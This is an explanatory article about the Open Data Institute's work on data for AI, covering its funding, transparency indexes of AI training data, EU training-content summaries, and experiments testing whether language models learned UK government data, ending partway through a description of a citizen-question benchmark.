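# The Open Data Institute and its work on data for AI

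## What the Open Data Institute is and why it works on AI

The Open Data Institute (ODI) is a non-profit organisation in London that does research, training and consultancy on how people publish, share and govern data. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who specialises in AI, founded it in 2012 to promote open data, which anyone may access, use and share. Since 2023 the ODI has devoted much of its research to AI. It argues that governments and companies debate AI models at length but say too little about the data that goes into them.

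The ODI is a private company limited by guarantee. It has no shareholders, and under the Open Data Institute's *Governance statement* it reinvests any trading surplus in the organisation. IT Pro reported in *Government reveals plans for Open Data Institute* that the UK government had committed up to £10 million over five years to launch the ODI, and wanted it to help start-ups and small businesses that use public datasets. Both founders are still there, Shadbolt as executive chair and Berners-Lee as president. The chief executive, Louise Burke, joined in 2012 and was previously finance chief and operations chief. Elena Simperl, a professor of computer science at King's College London, directs the research.

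The Open Data Institute is small and its finances look tight. It listed 32 staff on its team page in September 2026. Endole's *Open Data Institute*, a summary of the company's accounts for 2024, puts turnover at £4.12 million, down 27 per cent in a year, and staff at 43, down from 55. At the end of that year the company owed about £94,000 more than it owned. An undated page on the institute's website gives its operating costs as roughly £7 million, which is hard to reconcile with those accounts and may date from a year when the organisation was larger.

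The ODI's income comes from consultancy, training, research, partnerships, membership fees (more than 600 organisations belong) and grants. In one of the smaller jobs, the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates UK auditors and accountants, paid £34,385 for a few months of workshops on company reporting data, according to the contract notice *Digital Reporting Education & Outreach (DREO) Innovation sprint support* (2026). Grants can be far larger. 360Giving's *OPEN DATA INSTITUTE*, a page in a public register of grants, lists twelve since 2016, worth £9.6 million in total and all from public bodies. Sport England gave £5.7 million, the former business department £2 million and the former digital and culture department £1.9 million. The register covers only funders that publish in its format, and it omits the American foundations that fund the ODI's AI work.

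### Data infrastructure

Most of the ODI's work is based on the idea of data infrastructure, meaning datasets and the standards, tools, practices, organisations and communities that make them usable.

OpenActive, a project the ODI leads with Sport England, provides a common format for publishing leisure centre timetables. Without one, a wheelchair user who wants a swimming session may have to search every nearby centre's website, because each centre keeps its timetable in its own way. Once a centre publishes its sessions in the common format, any developer can include them in an app alongside everyone else's. According to the Open Data Institute's *Annual Review The ODI in 2023*, over 6,000 organisations had published data this way, and ParaSport had used it in a campaign that helps people find accessible activities. The timetables already existed, and the project added an agreed format and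 somebody to look after it. That work needs continued funding, and in late 2023 Sport England and the ODI had to commit to a further 18 months.

The ODI sorts data by who can access it, because much useful data can't be made public. Closed data, such as a firm's payroll, stays with its holder or subject. Shared data goes to particular people or groups, or to the public on restrictive terms. For example, a panel decides on access to the INSIGHT hub, a repository of eye scans for training AI models. Open data carries a licence that lets anyone use it and pass it on, including for profit. In *Five years of the ODI*, the organisation still calls open data the best foundation for data infrastructure, but accepts that closed and shared data are useful too.

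### Data trusts and Solid

The ODI was advising government on data for AI well before ChatGPT. In 2017 Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, an AI executive, reviewed the UK's AI industry for the government and recommended "data trusts" as a way for organisations to share data with AI developers without losing control of it. The ODI defined a data trust as a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data. In such a trust, several data holders would hand decisions about access to a separate body, and the people running it would have a duty to stick to an agreed purpose, regardless of who requested access.

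In the winter of 2018–19, the ODI tried the idea in three pilots with the Office for AI, then the government's AI policy unit. The ODI looked at pooling images and other records with WILDLABS, a conservation technology network, to train software to help tackle the illegal wildlife trade. It worked with WRAP, a waste charity, to find out whether food businesses could share figures on the food they throw away. It also worked with Greenwich's borough council and the Greater London Authority on city data, including energy use in council housing and parking for electric vehicles.

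The pilots lasted a few months and tested whether people could design a data trust. None produced a working trust, so they left open whether one could handle real data and real disputes. In April 2019, the ODI reported that it had found real demand for data trusts, but it treated them as one of several ways to look after data, and its legal advisers thought trust law was a poor fit. The ODI then worked more on "data institutions", its broader term for organisations that steward data on other people's behalf.

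Solid, Berners-Lee's own answer to the problem of control, is an open standard that lets people keep their personal data in their own store and decide which applications may read it, so companies do not each need to hold a copy. The Open Data Institute now stewards the standard.

### The data-centric AI programme

In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, the ODI launched a research programme on "data-centric AI". Engineers already used the phrase to mean improving an AI system by improving its training data, the text, images or other material from which a model learns. They leave the model's design alone, correct wrong labels, add missing cases and measure performance again. The ODI broadened the phrase to cover the "entire socio-technical data infrastructure of AI", including licences, standards and the communities around a dataset.

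The stretching made progress harder to check. Someone who relabels a thousand photographs can test whether the model's accuracy went up, but no single test shows whether the world's AI data infrastructure has improved. A fair amount of the ODI's later research supplies partial tests, including an index of what developers disclose about their data and experiments on whether language models have learned UK government data.

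The ODI gave the programme three aims: to make data "AI-ready", to help more people access and use AI data, and to make sure AI systems use data responsibly.

AI-ready data has the quality, format, description and legal status that let developers and AI systems use it reliably. The ODI worries that many AI datasets are small, synthetic or unrepresentative of the country or company where someone will use the model. Models then do well on the available data but worse on real problems. The ODI also wants people who build new datasets to respect copyright, data protection and workers' rights.

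Access is about who can get data and understand it. The ODI says safe access to datasets is one of the main obstacles for start-ups and small firms, along with computing power and skilled staff. It also says most datasets are badly documented, so newcomers can't tell what they are for or where they fail. The remedy is better metadata, the information that describes a dataset, such as its title, source, date, format and licence. The ODI has worked with MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium, on Croissant, a format that lets software read the metadata of machine-learning datasets. Omar Benjelloun of Google presented Croissant at an ODI event in October 2024, where, according to the ODI, some of the audience raised the cost of adopting it at scale.

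Responsible use is mainly up to developers, and the ODI proposed to explore whether they should have to share where their data came from and what has happened to it since. It also called for clearer licences, training for engineers and models that need less data.

These aims can conflict. The easier public data is to use, the more AI companies can take from it, which may discourage the people who maintain it. The ODI warned at the launch that people might stop contributing to and investing in open data, leaving AI developers with synthetic or poorer data.

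### "Without data, there is no AI"

"Without data, there is no AI" was the slogan of the ODI's 2023 summit, though the idea is older. *What do we mean by 'without data, there is no AI'?* (Snaith, 2023), a short paper for the ODI, explains the reasoning. Developers train a model on data, test it on more data, and feed it still more once it is in use, so a fault in the data can reach the people who use the product. Outsiders have difficulty finding such faults because many companies do not document the contents of their training data, even internally, according to a *Washington Post* investigation that Snaith cites. Snaith complained that recent regulatory announcements nevertheless focused on national security and the most advanced models, and that many left out transparency altogether.

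The paper's best evidence is an event from 20 December 2023, the day Snaith wrote it up. LAION, whose image datasets were used for the image generator Stable Diffusion, withdrew its datasets that day after Stanford researchers identified over 3,000 instances of child sexual abuse material in them. The researchers could check the datasets because LAION had published them, whereas nobody outside a company can check its private collection in this way.

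Another of Snaith's examples, ImageNet, supports the case for transparency less well. This large set of labelled photographs remained a research standard after critics had shown that it contains consequential biases. Seeing a fault in a dataset doesn't oblige anyone to fix it, so transparency needs to be backed by other pressure. Snaith does call for public audits and accountability for harm from bad data.

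Even if all this is true, AI's need for data does not show that data policy is the best way to reduce AI's harms. AI also needs chips, electricity and engineers, and a government could act on any of those, test models before release, or make companies liable for what their products do. Comparing these options requires knowing how much harm starts in the data and how easily a rule about data would prevent it. A data rule could do a lot about illegal images in a training set, or a medical model trained without data on patients like the one being treated. It would do very little about a fraudster who writes convincing emails with a model trained on fully licensed text.

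The ODI treats data as one of several ways to shape AI. At the launch it also named computing, governance and regulation, and Snaith raised the option of stopping AI development if the risks prove too big. The ODI's position makes most sense as a claim that data has been neglected, since it has had far fewer advocates than the other approaches. That claim is plausible but much weaker than the slogan. A stronger claim would need evidence on how many actual AI failures trace back to data. The ODI seems to have recognised this, since it planned in 2023 to study AI incident reports.

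Another reason for working on AI is the supply of data. Looking back on the programme's first year, the Open Data Institute said that access to data would have to change radically if companies wanted progress to continue at a similar rate. It thought it unlikely that a technical fix would drastically reduce the amount of data AI needs. If that forecast is wrong, and developers learn to get much more out of the data they already have, the people who control access to new data will have less influence over AI than the ODI supposes.

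### Who pays for the AI work

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, gave $250,000 to support the programme's launch and related research on data stewardship over twelve months. The foundation had already given the Open Data Institute (ODI) several grants. Other supporters include Omidyar, a philanthropic funder that also backed the ODI in its early years, and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

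The ODI therefore advises a government that also funds it. It contributed to the UK's AI action plan and has advised on the National Data Library, the government programme to make public-sector data easier to find and use. DSIT is responsible for both. In its profile on the networking site b2match, *The Open Data Institute*, the ODI describes itself as "independent of government" and also lists government grants among its income. Both can be true, because an independent board runs the company, not ministers. Still, an adviser has reasons to stay on good terms with a client, so the ODI's more favourable assessments of government work are worth checking against other evidence. More obviously, the ODI sells data training and consultancy, so it benefits if ministers decide that data is what matters.

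### Data Foundations for AI

In *State of the Data Nation*, a review of its five-year strategy, the Open Data Institute committed to keeping the same course until 2028, with particular attention to data that goes into AI systems. In September 2026 it extended this work to a wider set of governments by launching Data Foundations for AI in New York with the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data. Data Foundations for AI is for governments that want to use AI in public services and need to get their data in order first. Getting data in order involves governance and policy, technical systems, and staff and institutions able to manage data well. The Global Partnership brings contacts that a London institute would struggle to build alone. In *Shaping Data and AI for Fair, Sustainable Progress* (2025), it names the statistics offices of Ghana and Kenya, UNESCO and the World Bank among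 its partners.

People at the launch pressed the organisers on whether public participation belongs among these foundations. By that they meant the relationships and procedures through which citizens, including marginalised communities, influence how governments share and use data. In an October 2026 blog post, *The infrastructure we can’t afford to overlook in the race for AI*, the Open Data Institute took it as settled that these count as infrastructure, but left open "how explicitly" the definition should mention them. That is consistent with the ODI's usage since 2023, when "communities" was already on the list.

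A definition this wide is hard to work with, though. It is much harder for a ministry to tell whether a community had any real say over its health data than whether two of its databases exchange records. A ministry with both on its checklist will be tempted to finish the easier one and stop there. But the ODI also warned that consultation can't hold up every decision. At the launch, Ghana's Government Statistician, Alhassan Iddrisu, suggested a different test, which was to keep asking what the better data is for, whether healthcare, food security, climate action or public services that work.

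## Measuring what AI developers disclose about their training data

The ODI's first measurements in the data-centric programme were of AI data transparency, meaning public, understandable information about which data went into an AI system, where it came from and how developers handled it. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool wants to know whether the training images included patients like its own, and a photographer wants to know whether a company copied her work. Regulators need this information to check that developers obeyed the law. In a 2024 policy paper, the ODI added that ordinary users can better judge when to trust a system if they know how its makers built it.

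In a study for the ODI, Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024) give the example of illegal images in LAION-5B, one of the public image datasets that LAION withdrew in December 2023. The makers of Stable Diffusion had named LAION's data as their source, so users of the image generator could tell that the problem affected them. A written description of the dataset would probably not have exposed the images, because people can't describe contents they don't know about.

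Dataset documents describe who collected the data, how, and under what licence. Model documents describe a trained model and should name the datasets used to train it. System documents describe a product, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, and should name the model it uses. Someone harmed by a product has to trace it to the model and then to the data, and a gap in the documents at any stage stops them. Such gaps are common. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis which found that only 44.2 per cent of models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, had a model card, the standard document describing a model.

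### Systems that caused public concern

Worth and colleagues examined how much an outsider could find out about the training data of AI systems that had been involved in reported incidents. They took 642 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm or near-harm involving AI, and filtered them down to 135. These involved only 54 distinct systems, because some products appeared in several incidents.

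The researchers then looked for public information about the model inside each system. They couldn't identify the model in 29 of the 54 systems. They scored the other 25 on ten yes-or-no indicators, following the method of Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular scorecard of AI developers. The indicators cover whether the developer discloses the size of the data, its sources, who created it, and how the developer selected, curated and augmented it. They also cover disclosures about the filtering of harmful content, copyrighted material, licences and personal information.

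The 25 models averaged two points out of ten. Developers had published some information about curation for ten models (40 per cent) and about filtering out harmful data for ten (40 per cent). They gave the size of the data for nine (36 per cent) and its sources for six (24 per cent). No developer disclosed licences. Nine models scored zero. Worth and colleagues give this as 40 per cent of the sample, but nine out of 25 is 36 per cent.

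The 29 systems that dropped out matter more than the average. Adding them to the nine zeros leaves 16 systems out of 54 for which a member of the public could find any of this information at all. Better dataset documents would do nothing for the 29, since nobody outside could tell which dataset to look up. (Outsiders can sometimes infer training data from a model's behaviour, as the ODI has tried to do with UK government data, but they need to know which model they are testing.)

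The researchers used only public documents and did not contact the companies, so a developer with excellent internal records, or one that briefs its customers privately, could still score zero. The sample came from news reports, which tend to cover famous products and dramatic failures, so the percentages don't describe AI systems in general. Because the study had no comparison group of systems without incidents, it can't show that secretive developers cause more harm, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

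### The AI Data Transparency Index

A yes-or-no indicator doesn't distinguish helpful disclosures from useless ones. For example, a developer could earn the point for disclosing its filtering by reporting that it removed 12 per cent of the web pages it collected because they were low quality. A reader still couldn't tell from this whether the filter removed most of the text in a minority dialect. For that, the developer would also have to explain what rule it used and why.

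At a workshop in October 2024, participants made much the same complaint to the Open Data Institute. They saw sample sizes and basic statistics as a necessary foundation, but also wanted to know why developers had included or excluded certain data, how they had processed it and what alternatives they had considered. The ODI was then designing its own measure, the AI Data Transparency Index, for launch that December.

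The index grades how mature a developer's practice is. Developers at the high level publish detailed, accessible documents, use transparency tools consistently and explain the decisions they made. Those at the medium level meet some of the criteria but not all, and those at the low level share little information or information of poor quality. The Open Data Institute assessed 22 models and rated five high, six medium and eleven low. It took the low ratings as a sign of "a general reluctance to be open".

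Grading the usefulness of disclosures is closer to what readers want, but it is less precise. "Detailed" and "accessible" are judgements, so two assessors could reasonably place the same developer at different levels. Using only three levels also hides small improvements. Counting disclosures is cruder, but a company that disagrees with its score can point to the missing item.

Anyone building an index of usefulness also has to decide which users it is for. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, distinguishes four things a developer can release. A list of sources mostly helps people checking their rights, the exact mixture of data helps researchers who study models in theory, the filtering method helps anyone trying to repeat the work, and the full dataset helps open-source developers build on it. A developer could therefore serve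 one of these groups very well and the other three badly. Participants at the ODI's workshop had discussed how to serve several audiences without making the index impractical.

The Open Data Institute presented its findings at an AI conference in Philadelphia in February 2025, where it argued for minimum standards based on users' needs. It had planned to add more models and more stakeholders' views but doesn't appear to have done so, since the list of reports on its website still had only one entry for the index in September 2026. The grades therefore describe the models of 2024, which the leading companies have replaced several times since.

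### What the Stanford index adds

The three editions of Stanford's index give some indication of how disclosure has changed. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of them about data. The average score was just over 40 points, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

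Companies probably reduced their disclosure by less than the 17-point fall suggests. The researchers changed the indicators for 2025 and made several harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, all of them poorly, and without those four the average would have been about 49. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before. Much of the improvement in 2024 had come from facts that companies first published in such reports. But some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure. In 2025, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training.

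Training data remained one of the most opaque subjects in all three editions. Letting people download a model doesn't guarantee transparency. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all do so, and they averaged 30 points. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored roughly five times as many points as the rest on the resources that go into a model, including data, possibly because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

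The ODI's incidents study corroborates the Stanford index, as the ODI has said, but only in part, because the two share a set of questions. Their agreement shows that the pattern extends beyond the best-known models, but not that these are the right questions. The ODI's own index is the better attempt to identify the right questions.

### The EU code and the public summary

Most developers scored poorly on voluntary scorecards, so the ODI also tried to shape the rules. In 2024 it made five requests to the UK government, including one for transparency about the training data of high-risk models. It also sent the EU three rounds of comments on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act for companies whose models can do many kinds of task.

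The Open Data Institute wanted developers to disclose where their training data comes from, who owns the rights to it, what uses the licences allow, how they process it and the full legal name of any firm they pay to label it. It asked for this information in formats that software can read, such as Croissant. It also wanted developers to comply with "robots.txt" files, in which website owners state what automated crawlers may collect. Small firms could give approximate figures for some items.

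The EU published the final code in July 2025. It asks developers to describe how they obtained and selected their data, and it covers labelling and synthetic data, which the ODI welcomed. But developers who sign it have to give these documents only to the EU's AI Office and to companies that build on their models. The code only encourages them to consider making the information public. The ODI's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* called for public documentation, specific criteria in place of open text boxes, machine-readable formats, more information about the workers who label data, and published assessments of a model's effects on the public. It warned that without specific criteria, companies could engage in "transparency washing", appearing open while changing nothing.

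Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act separately obliges developers to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the AI Office. The six-page form covers the developer and model, the sources of data (public datasets, private datasets, web crawling, users and synthetic data) and the steps taken to respect copyright and remove illegal content. Developers can report the amount of data in broad ranges, and for crawled websites they list the top 10 per cent of domain names by volume. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that they may leave gaps if they explain why they can't reasonably recover the information.

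For months, most of the large companies ignored the form. The 2025 commentary *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, from the European think tank Open Future, reprints in full what OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about the data behind their newest models. None of the descriptions was longer than a short paragraph, and OpenAI's was a single sentence. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five completed summaries after an exhaustive search.

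On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counts 39 summaries that week. The lab is Blankvoort and Pandit's research group at Trinity College Dublin. By December 2026 its tally, in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80, with 46 models apparently still lacking a summary. Part of the increase may be due to the researchers getting better at finding summaries, but OpenAI, Google and Mistral had not completed the form in December 2025, and all three have published summaries since. The legal deadline seems to have prompted disclosures within a few months that three years of rankings had not.

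The lab gives each summary two grades for quality. The transparency grade measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade measures whether the intended readers can find it, understand it and act on it. This is close to the ODI's idea of grading for the reader, though the lab bases its grades on 242 separate checks. Pleias, a small developer, got A+ on both for one of its summaries. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. All 14 graded summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic got D+ for usefulness.

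The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The recipients included developers that had published no summary. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 3 per cent of annual turnover.

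### Reasons to keep quiet

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld details of how it built the training dataset, citing competition and safety. In response, the Open Data Institute quotes the writer Eryk Salvaggio, who argues by comparison that requiring airlines to disclose what is in the fuel tank doesn't hamper innovation. The comparison is somewhat weak, because AI companies compete on data but airlines don't compete on secret fuel recipes. Open Future argues more convincingly that all the large developers train their core models on more or less the same public web, so honest summaries would look nearly identical and reveal no real secrets.

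This argument works for a list of websites, but less well for the exact proportions of the data mixture or for material that companies now commission from experts or generate themselves, where they plausibly have something to protect. The EU template mostly covers less sensitive information, and it requires less detail about licensed data. Trade secrecy is therefore a decent reason to limit what companies must publish, but a poor one for leaving the form blank or nearly blank.

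Fear of lawsuits probably explains more of the silence. The *Washington Post* investigation that Snaith cited concluded that many companies don't document their data in case they find personal information or copyrighted work that they took without consent. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, so the risk is real. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* includes a warning that the EU's summaries may expose developers to legal claims. But this is a weak argument against disclosure, because helping people enforce their rights is one of the summary's stated purposes, and the ODI argues that regulators can't check whether a model complies with the law unless they can assess its data.

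Fear of being sued gives developers a reason to be vague, because honest disclosure gives their opponents evidence, while vagueness risks a fine only if the AI Office decides that it breaks the rules. The Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether a particular book or photograph is in the data. The owner still has to prove that in court. A newspaper may find its domain name in the top 10 per cent, but a photographer with a small website almost certainly won't.

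Cost is the weakest of the objections, at least for new models. Small developers, for whom the paperwork should be the greatest burden, have produced most of the best summaries. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate* (2026), an article on the website Tech Policy Press, reports that all of the first five summaries except Microsoft's, for its Phi model, got a passing grade, including those from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative. The small developers' good results are partly a selection effect, because developers who believe in openness keep good records from the start. A small firm that didn't would find it expensive to reconstruct them, and the ODI's proposal to accept approximate figures from small firms would help.

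*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes an enforcement gap: companies must disclose information, but there is no means of checking that it is accurate. The paper compares AI with food, where labels have been compulsory in the United States for decades and regulators still struggle to make sure they are right. It also describes an outcome gap, meaning that a company can comply fully with a disclosure rule without changing the behaviour that harms people.

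The Open Data Institute (ODI) concedes that transparency is no "silver bullet", but has written that it is a precondition for informed decisions and for regulation. To address the problem of disclosures going unread, the ODI proposes publishing them in a form that software can collect and compare, so that one researcher or regulator can go through hundreds at once. That should make them easier to read and gaps easier to spot, but it won't reveal false statements or make developers act on what they disclose.

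The three indexes grade documents and don't measure whether anyone used the information in them. A developer could move from low to high maturity without changing any dataset. In 2025 the ODI said it wanted to build evidence about which real needs transparency must meet to produce accountability. The most useful evidence would be cases in which someone read a disclosure, found a fault and got the developer to fix it. LAION comes close, but the researchers in that case had the data itself, which the EU's summary doesn't provide.

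## Testing whether language models have learned UK government data

AI developers disclose so little about their training data that an organisation usually has to infer from their models' behaviour whether they used its data. In 2024 the UK government was planning a National Data Library without knowing whether AI developers already used its guidance on gov.uk or the datasets on data.gov.uk, its open data portal. In *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider*, a technical paper for the ODI, Majithia and Simperl (2024) tried two ways of finding out. They made models forget government web pages and compared the answers before and after, and they asked models for figures from data.gov.uk. They concluded that government websites are an important source for AI and that data.gov.uk is not. They are probably right about the websites, though the experiment doesn't establish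 it, but their conclusion about data.gov.uk goes further than the evidence.

### Making a model forget

To measure what some pages contribute to a model, Majithia and Simperl used unlearning, which is further training that makes a model forget chosen material while keeping its other abilities. They took their method from other researchers, who had developed it to remove harmful or copyrighted material. Retraining the model without the pages would be the cleanest measure, but it is far too expensive, and outsiders don't have the rest of the training data.

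Ordinary training measures how badly a model predicts each next word of a text and adjusts the model to reduce that error, called the loss. Unlearning pushes the loss up on the text to forget. If $\theta_t$ is the model after $t$ steps and $L$ is its loss, each step should meet two conditions:

$$L(\theta_{t+1}(X^{\text{target}})) > L(\theta_t(X^{\text{target}}))$$

$$L(\theta_{t+1}(X^{\text{safe}})) \approx L(\theta_t(X^{\text{safe}}))$$

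The model gets worse at predicting the target pages but stays about as good at predicting unrelated "safe" text. Without the condition on safe text, the model might get worse at English in general, and its wrong answers about benefits would then not be evidence about the role of the benefits pages.

The target text was 20 government pages about welfare. Eleven covered Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, and most of the others covered Child Benefit and disability benefits for children. The safe text came from one Wikipedia article on English constitutional law. Majithia and Simperl ran 1,000 steps of unlearning on five small models: the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2B, and the chat version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B.

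Before and after unlearning, they asked each model 18 questions about the welfare topics on those pages, plus a control question about welfare in the United States. Majithia marked all 190 answers by hand. He counted poor language and formatting separately from errors of knowledge, such as a wrong figure, a missing condition or an invented rule.

After unlearning, knowledge errors rose by 42.6 per cent on average, while language errors barely increased and answers to the control question did not get noticeably worse. The effect depended heavily on the topic. Answers about mental health support for veterans didn't change, but answers about how Child Benefit interacts with Universal Credit got much worse. Majithia and Simperl then searched Google for each question and counted how many of the first ten non-government results could answer it. Unlearning had added more errors where fewer of these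 results could answer the question. They inferred that models depend most on government pages for subjects that few other websites cover.

### The Child Benefit example

In the paper's worked example, a single parent with two children and a low-paid part-time job asks whether they can claim Child Benefit and how it might affect their other benefits. Before unlearning, Llama's chat version answered that Universal Credit would fall by the amount of Child Benefit, because Child Benefit counts as income. Majithia found no inaccuracies in this. After unlearning, the model gave an answer that Majithia marked as an error: parents usually get Child Benefit on top of other benefits, but receiving income-based Jobseeker's Allowance, for example, might affect it.

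But the original answer is wrong. The official Universal Credit guidance, *Unearned income*, lists Child Benefit among the payments that don't count as income, and the anti-poverty charity CPAG gives the same rule. Child Benefit does count towards the benefit cap, a limit on a household's total benefits, so it can reduce some families' Universal Credit indirectly. Llama's answer gave a different reason, and a parent who believed it might not claim. The answer after unlearning is also flawed, but it starts with something broadly true. In *Open data infrastructure in the age of generative AI*, slides for a seminar in Bristol, Simperl (2026) still presented the original answer as correct and made worse by unlearning.

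One marking error doesn't invalidate an average over 190 answers. But the researchers chose to print this example, and they don't report using a second marker, who might have caught the error.

### What the added errors can show

According to Simperl's slides, if a model generates more false statements after unlearning, the government websites were a meaningful part of its training data. This doesn't follow, because unlearning can damage knowledge regardless of where the model learned it. Suppose a model had learned the Universal Credit rules from charities, newspapers and forums and had never been trained on gov.uk. Raising its loss on the gov.uk text would probably still damage that knowledge, because the pages state the same rules in similar words, and the test would wrongly identify gov.uk as the source.

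Unlearning one article can also remove facts that appear in others. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model on about six million Wikipedia articles and tried two standard unlearning methods on single articles. The model lost facts that also appeared in other articles about as fast as facts found only in the target. Majithia and Simperl did protect some safe text, but protecting an article on constitutional law would do little to preserve knowledge about benefits.

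Their control question was also too remote to detect this kind of damage. A question about a British benefit that the 20 pages didn't cover would have been a better check. They could also have run the unlearning on similar pages published after the models' training ended. If errors had risen just as much for those pages, the rise couldn't be evidence that a page was in the training data.

The link with Google results is more informative than the overall rise, but it has another explanation too. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) showed that models answer a factual question more accurately when more of their training documents are relevant to it. A model may therefore retain well-covered facts better after the same amount of unlearning, whether or not gov.uk was among the sources.

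The slides also include the reverse inference, that if unlearning changes nothing, the websites were probably absent from the training data. That contradicts the 2024 paper's explanation that the models could still answer the mental health questions from other sources after unlearning the government page.

Majithia and Simperl don't raise these criticisms of the reasoning. They concede that they tested few pages and only small models, but they call the unlearning study "demonstrably effective". A better reason to think that developers train on gov.uk is that all 20 pages were in Common Crawl before April 2024. Common Crawl is a public web archive widely used for training.

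### Recalling figures from data.gov.uk

The unlearning method needs text, but data.gov.uk mostly holds tables. For the recall experiment, Majithia and Simperl adapted a test in which other researchers had prompted GPT models for email addresses from their training data. One prompt was an unfinished sentence about the rate of stop and searches per 1,000 Black people in England and Wales in 2020/21, which the model had to complete with the correct figure, 52.6.

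They chose five datasets, on working smoke alarms, stop and search, injuries to rail workers, deaths linked to air pollution in London, and the prices farmers pay for supplies. The base models got four prompt templates: a plain sentence, a sentence naming the publisher, a short label and rows imitating a data file. Each template came with no examples, one example or five examples of figures from other years, which makes 12 prompts per dataset. The chat versions got one direct question. Across the three model families, that makes

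$$5 \text{ datasets} \times 3 \text{ families} \times (4 \times 3 + 1) \text{ prompts} = 195 \text{ tests.}$$

The models gave five correct answers, all about smoke alarms. Llama gave three and Qwen gave two. Both of Qwen's correct answers came from prompts that already included the figures for five other years, and the share of homes with a smoke alarm probably changes slowly enough to guess from those figures. Majithia and Simperl concluded from these results that "data.gov.uk is not a data provider for AI".

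The controls make that conclusion hard to accept. The researchers also asked for the Bank of England's interest rate and the UK population, which appear all over the web. Llama got most of the interest rate prompts right and about half of the population ones. Gemma got the interest rate right in three of 13 tests and never got the population right, while Qwen failed on both. Since Qwen couldn't produce the Bank of England's interest rate, its failure on the rail injury prompts is no sign that it never saw the rail data. Only Llama's 65 tests provide much evidence.

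Majithia and Simperl concede that the poor controls weaken the result, and that their prompts may not have suited Gemma and Qwen. They also accept that a refusal isn't evidence that a model hasn't learned the data, because chat training can teach a model to avoid giving statistics. The chat models declined 13 of their 15 questions, yet the total of 195 includes all 13.

The researchers don't acknowledge that a model can fail to recall a number it has seen. A model may not retain a figure that appears in only one spreadsheet, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the ways models lose or distort rare knowledge. A written answer may also understate what a model has learned, so *Revealing economic facts* (2025) looks for regional economic statistics, including British ones, in models' internal states. However, *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025)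 cites research in which models recalled certain past economic figures perfectly, so models can retain official figures. The ODI's result is best read as showing that a few small models couldn't state these figures on request. That matters to someone asking a chatbot, but the government can't infer from it whether developers left its files out of the training data.

Correct answers would have been ambiguous too, since other websites report some of the same figures. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains the general difficulty. To show that a model's behaviour is unusual, you need to know how it would have behaved without the data, and outsiders can't train a second model without that data to find out.

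They suggest ways round this. One that would suit a government is to put a random nine-digit code in each dataset before publishing it. There are a billion possible codes, so a model that wasn't trained on the dataset has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking the true code among its 1,000 most likely. A high rank would therefore be strong evidence that the model was trained on the dataset, but a low rank would prove little, since the model might have been trained on the code without retaining it. The test also works only on models whose word probabilities outsiders can measure.

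### Putting citizens' questions to chatbots

The 2024 experiments are now mostly of historical interest because the models were tiny by current standards and had no web search. The ODI's later work measures how well chatbots answer the public's questions, regardless of where their knowledge comes from. It started in 2025 with *OpenGovCorpus* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues), a set of about 7,500 questions and answers based on gov.uk. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) expanded the set to 22,066.

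To build the benchmark, the researchers collected 2,781 gov.uk pages and had a Qwen model write questions as if from people of different ages, incomes and regions, along with reference answers. They based the phrasing on real posts from forums such as Reddit. They then tested 11 models without letting them look anything up.

A small Llama model split each answer into separate claims and judged which of them the reference answer supported. The score combines precision, the share of claims with support, and recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, capped at 1. If the reference has four facts and a chatbot makes eight claims, four of them supported, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1. The score is their harmonic mean:

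$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

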